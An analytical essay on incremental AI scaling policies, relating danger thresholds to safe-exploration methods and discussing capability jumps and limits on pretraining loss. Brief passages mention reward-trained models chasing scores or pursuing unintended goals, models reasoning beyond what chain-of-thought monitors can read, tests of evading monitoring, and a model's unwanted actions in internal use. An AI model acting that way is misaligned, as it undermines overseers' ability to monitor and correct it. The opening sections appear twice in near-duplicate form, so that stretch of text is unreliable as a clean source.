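# Designing incremental AI scaling policies that tolerate occasional capability jumps

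## How an incremental scaling policy relies on smooth growth

AI developers make their systems more capable mainly by using more computing power ("compute"), more training data, and more research effort on better methods. Some of the resulting abilities could cause severe harm, for instance by helping an attacker break into critical infrastructure. An incremental scaling policy is a rule for approaching such abilities gradually. It sets how far the developer may scale up next, what the developer tests afterward, and which results permit another increase.

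An incremental scaling policy is appealing because the developer doesn't need a long-range forecast, such as what a system trained on a hundred times more compute will be able to do. The developer only needs to know how much capability can change between one test and the next. The policy therefore depends on the smoothness assumption, which is the belief that capability changes by no more than a known amount in one step. Without that assumption, the developer can't conclude anything about the next system from a good test result.

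### The four parts of a policy

An incremental scaling policy has four parts. The step is one permitted increase in inputs (say, 50% more training compute) between two evaluations. The evaluation is the set of tests the developer runs after the step to estimate how capable the system has become. The danger threshold is the capability level at which a system could cause severe harm without safeguards that are not yet in place. The rule for going on uses the test result and the threshold to determine whether the developer takes another step or halts.

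To apply the threshold, a developer has to turn it into a test score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this for misuse, meaning harm that a user deliberately causes with the system's help. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.) The company defines capability levels at which misuse could occur and maps each one to a score on a suite of tasks. The argument is that a model scoring below that level lacks the ability to do the harm in question and needs no special protection. If a model scores above it, the company has to secure the model against theft and prevent bad actors from putting it to dangerous uses. A developer that finishes these safeguards can raise the danger threshold and continue,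 but the threshold is a fixed limit within one stretch of scaling.

If a policy permits the next scaling step whenever the latest score is below the threshold, a system just under the threshold will pass the check and may cross the threshold during that step. Crossing the threshold during a step that the policy had permitted as safe is called overshoot. To prevent it, the rule must account for how much the score could rise in the next step, which requires a bound on that increase.

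### Safe exploration and the Lipschitz rule

Engineers have studied a version of this problem extensively. They need to tune a machine but can only learn how it responds by trying different settings, and a bad setting can break the machine or hurt a patient. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) required every setting tried, not only the final choice, to score above a safety threshold, and they introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt to do this. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to handle several safety conditions at once and used it to tune the controller of a small four-rotor drone.

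SafeOpt starts from a few settings that the user already knows to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that, for a robot, a simulation or domain knowledge can often supply some, though they usually perform poorly. The algorithm then adds a new setting only if the limit on how fast the unknown function can change guarantees that the setting is safe. This limit is a Lipschitz constant, L, which means that the function's values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between them. If a tested setting scores well above the safety threshold, every setting within a certain distance of it is also safe. The algorithm can try those, and the results may show that settings further out are safe too. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the largest region reachable in this way as the result of repeating this step until no more settings qualify.

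If a dangerous region separates the starting point from a better setting, SafeOpt never reaches that setting. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore judge their algorithm against the best setting it could safely reach, which may be worse than the best setting overall.

For AI scaling the picture is simpler, because the developer moves along a line of growing inputs. Write c for current capability, D for the danger threshold, d for the size of the next step, and L for the most capability that one unit of input can add. A robot has to stay above a floor and the AI developer has to stay below a ceiling, so the signs flip. The rule becomes: take a step of size d only if

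c + L·d < D.

A short induction proves that this rule keeps every step safe. Capability starts below D, since otherwise the developer should not begin scaling. Suppose that after some number of steps capability is c, which is still below D. If the rule forbids the next step, capability stays at c. If the rule allows it, the new capability is at most c + L·d, by the definition of L, and the rule allows a step only when c + L·d is below D. Capability therefore remains below D after every step.

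The proof uses L only once, to bound the capability of a system that does not exist yet. Without L, the developer still has a test result and a threshold to compare it with, but the argument puts no limit on how capable the next system could be.

Suppose a capability index stands at 80, the danger threshold is 100, and ordinary growth adds at most 4 points a step. The policy then permits four steps even if each adds the full 4 points, since the index would reach only 96. At 96, another step could bring the index to 100, which is no longer below the threshold, so the policy halts scaling.

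The developer could have worked that out before taking any step. If growth never exceeds 4 points, four steps in a row are safe with no testing in between. Testing can allow the developer to take more steps. Suppose the first step brings only 2 points, to 82. The rule now permits four more steps, to 98 at worst, so the developer has gained a step that it could not have counted on at the start. As long as the smoothness assumption holds, the protection comes from L, and the evaluations after the first one keep the policy from stopping too early. People tend to credit the tests with the protection, I suspect because the tests are more visible.

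## How an incremental scaling policy relies on smooth growth

AI developers make their systems more capable mainly by using more computing power ("compute"), more training data, and more research effort on better methods. Some of the resulting abilities could do severe harm, for instance by helping an attacker break into critical infrastructure. An incremental scaling policy is a rule for approaching such abilities gradually. It sets how much the developer may scale up next, what the developer tests afterward, and which results permit another increase.

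An incremental scaling policy is appealing because the developer doesn't have to predict what a system with a hundred times more compute will be able to do. The developer only needs to know how much capability can change between one test and the next, which is a much narrower question. The whole policy depends on the smoothness assumption, the belief that capability changes by no more than a known amount in one step. Without that assumption, the developer can infer little about the next system from a good test result.

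### The four parts of a policy

An incremental scaling policy has four parts. The step is one permitted increase in inputs between two evaluations, such as 50% more training compute. The evaluation is the set of tests the developer runs after the step to estimate the system's capability. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a system could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. The continuation rule specifies how the developer uses the test results and the threshold to decide whether to take another step or halt.

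To apply the threshold in practice, a developer has to express it as a test score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this for misuse, meaning harm that a user deliberately causes with the system's help. The company defines capability levels at which misuse could occur and maps them to scores on a suite of tasks. If a model scores below the line, the company can argue that it lacks the ability to do that harm and so needs no special protection. If a model scores above the line, the company has to secure it against theft and keep bad actors away from its dangerous uses. A developer that finishes these safeguards can raise the danger threshold and continue scaling, but within one stretch of scaling the threshold is a fixed upper limit.

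A rule that allows scaling to continue whenever the latest score is below the danger threshold is unsafe, because a system just under the threshold passes the check and the next step can take it over. Crossing the threshold during a step that the policy had permitted as safe is called overshoot. To prevent it, the rule has to account for the next step as well as the current score, which requires a bound on how much one step can add.

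### Safe exploration and the Lipschitz rule

Engineers face a well-studied version of this problem when they tune a machine without knowing how it responds to its settings. They can only find out by trying settings, and a bad one can break the machine or hurt a patient. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) required every setting tried, not only the final choice, to score above a safety threshold, and presented an algorithm for this called SafeOpt. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to handle several safety conditions at once and used it to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors.

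SafeOpt starts from a few settings that the user already knows to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that, for a robot, a simulation or domain knowledge can often supply some, though these usually perform poorly. The algorithm then expands outwards, admitting a new setting only if it must be safe given how fast the unknown function can change. A Lipschitz constant, L, limits that rate, so the function's values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. If a tested setting clears the safety threshold by a wide margin, every setting within a certain distance of it is safe too. The algorithm can try those, and the results may show that settings further out are also safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes the largest region reachable in this way as the result of repeating the expansion until no more settings qualify.

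If a range of unsafe settings lies between the starting point and a better setting, SafeOpt never reaches the better one. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore judge their algorithm against the best setting it could safely reach, which may be worse than the best setting overall.

For AI scaling the picture is simpler, because the developer moves along a line of growing inputs. Write c for current capability, D for the danger threshold, d for the size of the next step, and L for the most capability that one unit of input can add. A robot has to stay above a floor and the AI developer has to stay below a ceiling, so the signs flip. The rule becomes: take a step of size d only if

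c + L·d < D.

We can prove by induction that this keeps every step safe. Capability starts below D, since otherwise the developer should not start. Suppose that after some number of steps capability is c, which is still below D. If the rule forbids the next step, capability stays at c. If the rule allows it, the new capability is at most c + L·d, by the definition of L, and the rule allows a step only when c + L·d is below D. So capability is below D after the next step too, and therefore for as long as the policy runs.

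The proof uses L only once, to bound the capability of a system that does not exist yet. Nothing else in the argument provides information about that system. Without L, the developer could still compare a test result with a threshold, but the argument would place no limit on the next system's capability.

Suppose a capability index stands at 80, the danger threshold is 100, and ordinary growth adds at most 4 points a step. The rule then permits four steps, since even if each adds the full 4 points, the index only reaches 96. A fifth step could bring it to 100, which is no longer below the threshold, so the policy halts scaling.

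The developer could have worked that out before taking any step. If growth never exceeds 4 points per step, four steps in a row are safe with no testing in between. Testing can show that more steps are safe. If the first step adds only 2 points, to 82, the rule permits four more steps, to 98 at worst, so the developer can take five steps in total instead of four. As long as the smoothness assumption holds, the protection comes from L, and the later evaluations mostly keep the policy from stopping too early.

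### Where the bound comes from

Safe exploration's main weakness is also its reliance on a bound, and SafeOpt needs two. Because its measurements are noisy, it relies not only on L but also on a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the unknown function that gives every setting, tried or untried, a best estimate and a band of uncertainty. The safety proof requires the true function to lie inside the band everywhere, and the formula for a wide enough band contains the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm measures how irregular the function is by the standards of the chosen model. It is small for a function that varies gently and large for one that swings up and down over short distances. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the function, as long as the norm stays under the bound.

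The user has to supply that bound before the first trial. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known mathematical characterisations of the norm and finds no way to derive a number from realistic knowledge about a machine. Several of the characterisations yield only lower bounds when computed, but safety requires an upper bound. Choosing a huge number doesn't help either, because the uncertainty band becomes so wide that no new setting qualifies as safe and the algorithm gets stuck. Nobody has a good sense of what would count as huge for this quantity anyway.

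Every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of avoided the problem by setting the width of the band by rule of thumb. When they tested SafeOpt on a synthetic function with the band set at two standard deviations, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried at least one unsafe setting. With the proper formula and the true norm, no run did. They also tested the proper formula with a norm bound of 2.5, which was too small because they had generated their test functions with a norm of 10. This time 1,338 runs failed, although the formula should have kept the failure rate to at most 1 per cent, or about 100 runs. The function was well behaved and the algorithm followed its procedure correctly each time, so a wrong number for smoothness was enough to cause the failures.

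Their repair removes the statistical model from the safety decision. Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, decides whether a new setting is safe using only the latest measurement, a known limit E on the measurement error, and L. Applied to scaling, the rule is m + E + L·d < D, where m is the measured capability. The same induction as above proves that an unsafe trial cannot happen if both bounds hold, whereas SafeOpt guarantees only that one is improbable. The Gaussian process still picks which of the safe settings to try next, so a bad model can waste trials but can't make one unsafe. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's conditional proof that it will find the best reachable setting, though it explored well in the experiments.

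Fiedler and colleagues also observe that the proof requires less than a Lipschitz constant. It works with any limit on change that starts at zero and grows continuously with distance, and the limit only has to hold in the dangerous direction. For scaling, this means that a sudden loss of capability does not invalidate the argument, and that capability growth need not be proportional to inputs.

LoSBO asks the user to trust a limit on the rate of change, L, instead of a bound on the RKHS norm. An engineer can picture and argue about this limit, unlike an RKHS norm, but still has to supply it to the algorithm. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) presents a variant of SafeOpt that doesn't need L, but it relies entirely on the statistical model, which has smoothness built into it.

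### How far the analogy carries over to AI

Capability has many dimensions, and a single index hides most of them. A model can improve little on average but a great deal at finding software vulnerabilities. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extends LoSBO to several safety conditions, each with its own L and error limit. A setting qualifies only if it passes every condition. The method was used to tune the steering of a self-driving car on a test track without violating any of them. An AI developer could likewise keep one inequality for each dangerous capability and limit each scaling step to what the tightest one allows, though this works only for capabilities the developer has thought to list.

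A harder problem is that L is unknown. Menn and colleagues write that practitioners cannot prove such assumptions but must be able to judge them, and for a car controller they suggest a sensitivity analysis or simulation data. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is a trend line through a series of smaller training runs, but extending that line to the next model already assumes smooth growth. Measuring L directly is circular, as Fiedler and colleagues describe, because the estimate requires trials that must already be safe. The largest gain so far shows that L is at least that big, but the proof needs an upper limit on L.

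Choosing a very large L to be safe mostly prevents scaling. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) remarks that the worst-case constant one can justify in advance is typically so large that it prohibits expansion. With the invented numbers, if a single step could add 20 points, the policy would forbid even the first step, because 80 + 20 is already 100.

A scaling step is also harder to undo than a change to a drone's settings. If a drone flies badly with one setting, its operator can return to the previous one, provided the drone hasn't crashed. A scaling step leaves behind a trained model, and the evaluation comes after the training, so a test can reveal an overshoot but cannot prevent it. Sometimes the developer can still contain the result. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed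 new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It could do this because the model had stayed inside the company. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), or a thief has copied them, the developer cannot withdraw those copies.

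The same episode is relevant to E, the limit on measurement error. OpenAI's account concerns unwanted actions rather than a hidden gain in capability, but in both cases the tests can miss something, and nobody knows in advance by how much. LoSBO requires a figure for that error, so an AI developer who wanted to apply the rule literally would lack both of the numbers it requires.

### Approximate continuity

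AI developers rely on the same premise anyway, stated in prose. Shah and colleagues list "approximate continuity" among the core assumptions of Google DeepMind's approach. They define it as the assumption that general AI capabilities will scale fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, research and development (R&D) effort, and data, with no large discontinuous jumps relative to those inputs. (Their evidence is mainly the rarity of such jumps in other technologies and on broad AI benchmarks.)

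The assumption of smooth growth plays the same role as L in the induction. It lets the company test its safety methods on current systems, discover its mistakes as capabilities grow, and prepare only for abilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale. Without it, a safety plan would have to withstand arbitrarily capable systems from the start. Shah and colleagues write that if progress went in a single step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, the company would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

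The assumption is that capability grows smoothly relative to inputs, not calendar time. The paper treats the automation of AI research by AI systems as a serious possibility. If that happened, R&D effort and capability could both multiply within a short time. This would look like a jump over calendar time, even though the assumption still held. The developer therefore has to measure steps in compute, data and research effort, because a schedule of one evaluation every three months puts no limit on d.

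In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, the podcast host Filan raised the concern that people need time to run a test, think about the result and build a safeguard, and won't have it if capability advances too fast. Albanie responded with something close to a working stepwise policy, in which the company would continuously assess "safety buffers projected into the future" and carry out the tests and mitigations that the next stage required. As progress sped up, those checks would come closer together, and if the company could not do them with enough confidence, development would have to stop. Albanie accepted Filan's example of a developer whose current safeguards are good for the next doubling of R&D input, and who has worked out new ones that reach further by the time that input has grown 1.3-fold. He also conceded that if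 progress were fast, AI systems would have to do much of this work themselves.

Approximate continuity is looser than a Lipschitz bound. It gives no number from which to calculate a permitted step, and it allows exceptions. Shah and colleagues accept sudden improvements that do not take a model from incapable to reliable in one go, are rare enough to handle at reasonable expense, and are confined to a narrow ability, though they add that less predictable progress calls for wider safety margins. This probably describes AI progress more realistically than a strict bound does, but it is not enough for the proof. The induction fails at the first step that adds more than L·d, however rare such steps are, leaving only an expectation that things will usually go well.

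OpenAI reasons in a similar way to Google DeepMind. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a single discontinuous moment and now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In such a "continuous world", it argues, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, asks what "continuous" means here and argues that a company whose plan depends on unproven assumptions should take responsibility for proving them. The question is fair, because "continuous" could mean that capability never moves more than 4 points in a step or that it never moves more than 40. With the threshold 20 points away, only the 4-point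 limit would be useful.

### The example with jumps

The system in the earlier example is at 80, with a threshold of 100 and ordinary growth of at most 4 points a step. If each step also has an independent 5 per cent chance of a capability jump, a gain larger than the smoothness assumption allows, and jumps average 10 points, then the probability of no jump in the four steps that the rule permits is 0.95⁴, or about 0.815. A developer who follows the policy exactly therefore still has about an 18.5 per cent chance of at least one jump during those steps.

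Whether a capability jump causes an overshoot depends on its size and on how close the system already is to the threshold. If a system scoring 80 gains 10 points at once, it ends up somewhat above 90, the next evaluation detects the change, and the rule allows another step or two before scaling must stop. If a system scoring 92 gains the same 10 points, it passes the threshold before the next evaluation can detect the jump.

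Slower ordinary growth can make a jump more likely before the policy halts, because it allows more steps. If each ordinary step added 1 point instead of 4, and the rule still allowed for 4, it would permit sixteen steps before halting at 96. With the same 5 per cent chance of a jump at each step, the probability of at least one jump in those sixteen steps would be 56 per cent.

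## What counts as a capability jump

A sudden gain in test results, such as the jumps of about 10 points in the example so far, can have several causes, and a developer should respond to them differently. The scoring may make a gradual improvement look sudden. Capability may have risen steeply but passed through intermediate levels that smaller steps would have revealed, or it may have skipped those levels altogether. Or growth may have sped up permanently, in which case the next step will also exceed the old limit.

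### Pass-or-fail scoring

Suppose a task has ten parts and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the completion rate rises from 0.6 per cent to 2.8, 10.7 and 34.9 per cent. Accuracy on each part improves by the same amount each time, but someone who counts only completed tasks sees little change and then a rapid rise.

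Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that small models seemed to lack and large ones seemed to have. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers with a measure that gives partial credit, the improvement looked gradual. Scoring doesn't explain every case, though. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that on some benchmarks, even with partial credit, models performed no better than chance until their pretraining loss (roughly, how badly they predict text) fell below a certain value.

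For a dangerous capability, the pass-or-fail score may be the one that matters. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discusses Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026 that was unusually good at hacking. He writes that earlier models could find single flaws in software, while Mythos could combine five flaws that an attack needed all at once. He suspects that any discontinuity came from this feature of cyberattacks, not from an off-trend rise in intelligence. With five parts, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the success rate of the whole attack from 8 to 59 per cent. Four of the five flaws may be useless to an attacker, so harm can arrive suddenly even when the underlying skill grew steadily. Partial credit lets the developer see progress towards the attack, but the danger threshold should still be set on the complete attack.

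A test can also produce a false jump when it runs out of hard questions. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a human would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the estimate for the leading model two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. This is a problem with E, the limit on measurement error described in the previous section, and it leaves open whether L has also failed.

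### Steep rises and true breaks

The system at 80 has a danger threshold of 100 and ordinarily gains at most 4 points per step. Suppose one step raises its index to 92. If the developer had divided that step into quarters and tested after each, the readings might have been 82, 85, 89 and 92. Ordinary growth allows at most 1 point per quarter-step, so the first reading would already have been a warning, 18 points below the threshold.

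The readings might also have been 80, 80, 92, 92 and 92. If the developer divides the second quarter into ten parts, nine of them add nothing and one adds 12 points. In a true break like this, no step is small enough to produce a system at 86, though smaller steps let the developer locate the break more precisely.

Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) contrasts a mathematical step function with a curve that merely looks like one from a distance, and argues that many disagreements about AI safety depend on which of the two people have in mind. In practice, only the curve contains systems "somewhere in between". Kulveit's example is a developer who keeps testing a large model on deception tasks during training. If capability is continuous, one training update can't take the model from very bad at deception to lethally good at it, so at some point the developer should have a model that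 tries to deceive and does it poorly.

A commenter on the post objected by imagining a training algorithm that brings a model to a preschooler's level in 24 hours and to superintelligence in the next 24. This progress is continuous, but the commenter doubted that continuity would make anyone safer. Kulveit replied that developers choose whether to continue training, and with sensible oversight should notice and stop at roughly human level. I think Kulveit is right that continuity makes it possible to stop in time, but this depends on the developer already having fast tests running. If no test is run during those 48 hours, a steep continuous rise is as dangerous as a discontinuous jump.

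Test results can't prove that a break is real, because they only show that no intermediate level appeared at the spacing the developer tried. A capability can also jump as one input changes but vary smoothly with another. As another commenter pointed out, a tiny change in a setting can lead to very different end states even in a system that changes continuously over time. Two training runs with nearly identical settings might finish at 80 and 92, with no setting that yields 86, although the second model passed through 86 during its training. A developer who tested only finished models would see a break and miss the continuous rise during the run.

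### A lasting change in the growth rate

Suppose growth rises from 4 points a step to 7 and stays there. The index goes from 80 to 87, then to 94. A developer who still believes L is 4 calculates 94 + 4 = 98, takes the step, and overshoots to 101. One who had revised L to 7 after the first surprise would have calculated 94 + 7 = 101 and stopped.

The developer can't tell from the first reading of 87 which situation they are in. If a one-off gain of 3 points came on top of ordinary growth, the next reading will be at most 91. If the growth rate has changed, it will be 94. The developer needs at least one more step to tell the difference, and probably several if the measurements are noisy.

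Whether Mythos was a capability jump is still an open question. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who says he left Anthropic over its pace, sees Mythos as one point on a curve whose growth keeps accelerating, not as an exception. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that redraws METR's chart of Anthropic models, finds that a one-off jump at Mythos fits well if the growth rate also rises to 1.63 times its earlier value. Both readings imply faster growth after Mythos, but they differ on how much of the gain at Mythos itself will recur.

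### Capability jumps relative to an axis

All of these definitions describe capability gains relative to a "step", so a policy has to specify how it measures steps. The main candidates are calendar time, training compute and pretraining loss. A gain that is a jump on one of these measures can be ordinary growth on another.

Kulveit responds to people who cite sudden gains during the training of language models by distinguishing continuity in real time from continuity in learning time. He gives the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two Go-playing programs from Google DeepMind. The leap between them is much less pronounced when measured by learning effort than by calendar time.

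The relation is simple arithmetic:

capability gained per month = capability gained per unit of input × units of input added per month.

A jump over calendar time can come from either factor. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 4 points to the index and the developer normally doubles compute once a quarter. Then a new data centre opens, the developer trains the next model with eight times the compute (three doublings), and the index rises by 12 points in a quarter. The gain per doubling is still 4 points. A policy that defined a step as one doubling would have required evaluations at 84 and 88 on the way to 92. Mythos may be partly an example of this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd cautions that it is a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might be unable to sustain, could explain it.

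Conversely, if the developer keeps compute fixed and finds a training method that adds 12 points, a chart against compute shows a vertical line. One of Kulveit's commenters describes an extreme version, in which an AI system begins to improve itself. Its capability rises rapidly while its compute stays constant, so the change looks continuous only when plotted against time.

The capability scale is also a choice, since nobody has shown that one index point represents the same improvement at 140 as at 80. Rescaling can make a steep rise look gentle, but the danger threshold moves with the scale, so the developer is no safer. No continuous rescaling can remove a true break, because there would still be no system with a score in the gap.

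### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

The choice of axis became a practical dispute in late 2026. In November OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies pace themselves by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

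Pachocki reports losses on a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code; a lower loss is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of 37 per cent for the correct next token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 per cent, and could make productive use of written step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been posing open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year when it moved to a model at about 0.76, or 47 per cent, and groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, around 50 per cent, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

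His proposal has the form of an incremental scaling policy. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow.

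The proposal doesn't depend on capability growing smoothly as loss falls. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer therefore has no L for calculating how much capability a 0.01 drop in loss can add, and can't derive the limit from the inequality in the previous section. The limit is better understood as a pause at the lowest loss developers have experience with, until monitoring improves.

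The mathematics results don't necessarily reflect a true break in loss. Solving an open problem has many parts but is scored pass or fail, so gradual improvement could produce the same pattern. Pachocki gives neither the previous model's loss nor partial-credit scores for failed attempts, and without these we can't distinguish a scoring artefact from a steep rise. Pachocki thinks a similar transformation of AI research is plausible, and for someone concerned about that, the distinction may come too late to help.

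Triggering evaluations by drops in loss has an advantage over scheduling them by date, because they become more frequent when loss falls faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a breakpoint in February 2026. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second. Under a policy of annual evaluations, loss would fall about seven times as far between evaluations after the breakpoint as before. A policy that required an evaluation after each fixed drop in loss would instead make evaluations about seven times as frequent.

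Whether the faster rate will last is disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. If so, much of the steep line is one-time catch-up. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation.

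Equal drops in loss also don't correspond to equal gains in capability. Even a perfect model can't reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. Pachocki notes that smaller drops in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. If the floor were 0.60, a drop from 0.80 to 0.78 would remove a tenth of the avoidable error, while a drop from 0.64 to 0.62 would remove half. A policy with a fixed step of 0.02 would therefore allow larger and larger steps in capability.

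### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with his company's loss curve and a list of drawbacks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises tasks such as coding and science problems and receives rewards for success. Large amounts of RL can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

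The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the figures Kaplan used to support this. They compare the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
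| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Two of these models, o1 and o3, are reasoning models, trained with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. A loss limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have almost the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140.

Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning raises capability without lowering loss. He tracks loss anyway because he thinks pretraining creates the latent abilities that later training draws out. GPT-4 could reason productively at a loss of 0.91, which motivated OpenAI's work on reasoning models. This may well be true, but it creates a problem for a policy that relies on tests. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. If the ability was latent all along, evaluators would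 have needed 21 months of other people's research to find it, and the policy would have recorded almost no steps in between.

Kaplan's argument is weaker for the danger of models reasoning in ways a monitor can't read. IT之家 reports that he accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning internally, without writing it in the chain of thought. Pachocki's suggested milestone concerns this ability to monitor reasoning. Two models with the same index score may differ in how much they can reason internally, and pretraining loss could be a better guide to that than the index.

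Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more RL, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue unintended goals. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a metric becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. He would instead combine several measures, including the ECI, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, resident external auditors, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor.

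### Unused progress behind a limit

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, took a position between those of the two companies. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge a loss limit worth adopting but worse than other ways of slowing AI progress. They agree that it misses gains made after pretraining. They think it plausible that further RL on today's pretrained models would be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even more capable systems without breaching the limit.

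Larsen and colleagues also show how easily a company could game the number. If a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite on any test text that contains a Z, even though the model could be extremely capable in every other way. An auditor would catch that trick quickly, but it would be harder to judge subtler changes, such as splitting text into tokens differently or training for something other than predicting the next token. They would want technical auditors who could inspect the training data and algorithms, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

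Their point about overhang matters most for a policy of small steps. If a limit stops developers from training models with lower loss but leaves research alone, researchers keep finding better methods that go unused. When the limit ends, or a company breaks it, the first new model can use all of them at once. If the methods found during a pause are worth three ordinary steps, a developer who resumes with what looks like one step gains 12 points from those methods alone, so the pause has led to a capability jump. According to gw, something similar happened at OpenAI without any limit, when two years of delayed pretraining research took effect together.

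Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that developers might lift the limit gradually. In the example, developers would introduce the three steps' worth of new methods one step at a time, with an evaluation after each.

### Was o1 a jump?

Relative to the change in loss, o1 was a capability jump by any standard, since it gained 15.5 AECI points over GPT-4o with no measurable drop in loss. The step size d in the inequality c + L·d < D is therefore zero, so the rule would permit a gain of this size even if the starting system were half a point below the danger threshold.

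In compute, the answer depends on which compute the developer counts. The nearly identical losses suggest that little of the gain came from more pretraining, so o1 is close to a vertical line there as well. But OpenAI's charts for o1 showed its score on a mathematics competition rising in a nearly straight line as the compute for RL increased tenfold and then tenfold again. The score rose even faster with more compute at the moment of answering, where a hundredfold increase took it from about 20 to about 80 per cent. On these axes o1 was a steep but continuous rise, and a developer could have stopped partway to test. (The charts had no numbers on the compute axis, so outsiders couldn't use them to calculate a safe step.)

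Several AI rules predate the shift to reasoning at inference time. Caputo (2025) observes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments had largely based their laws on the assumption that more advanced capabilities would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were making this shift.

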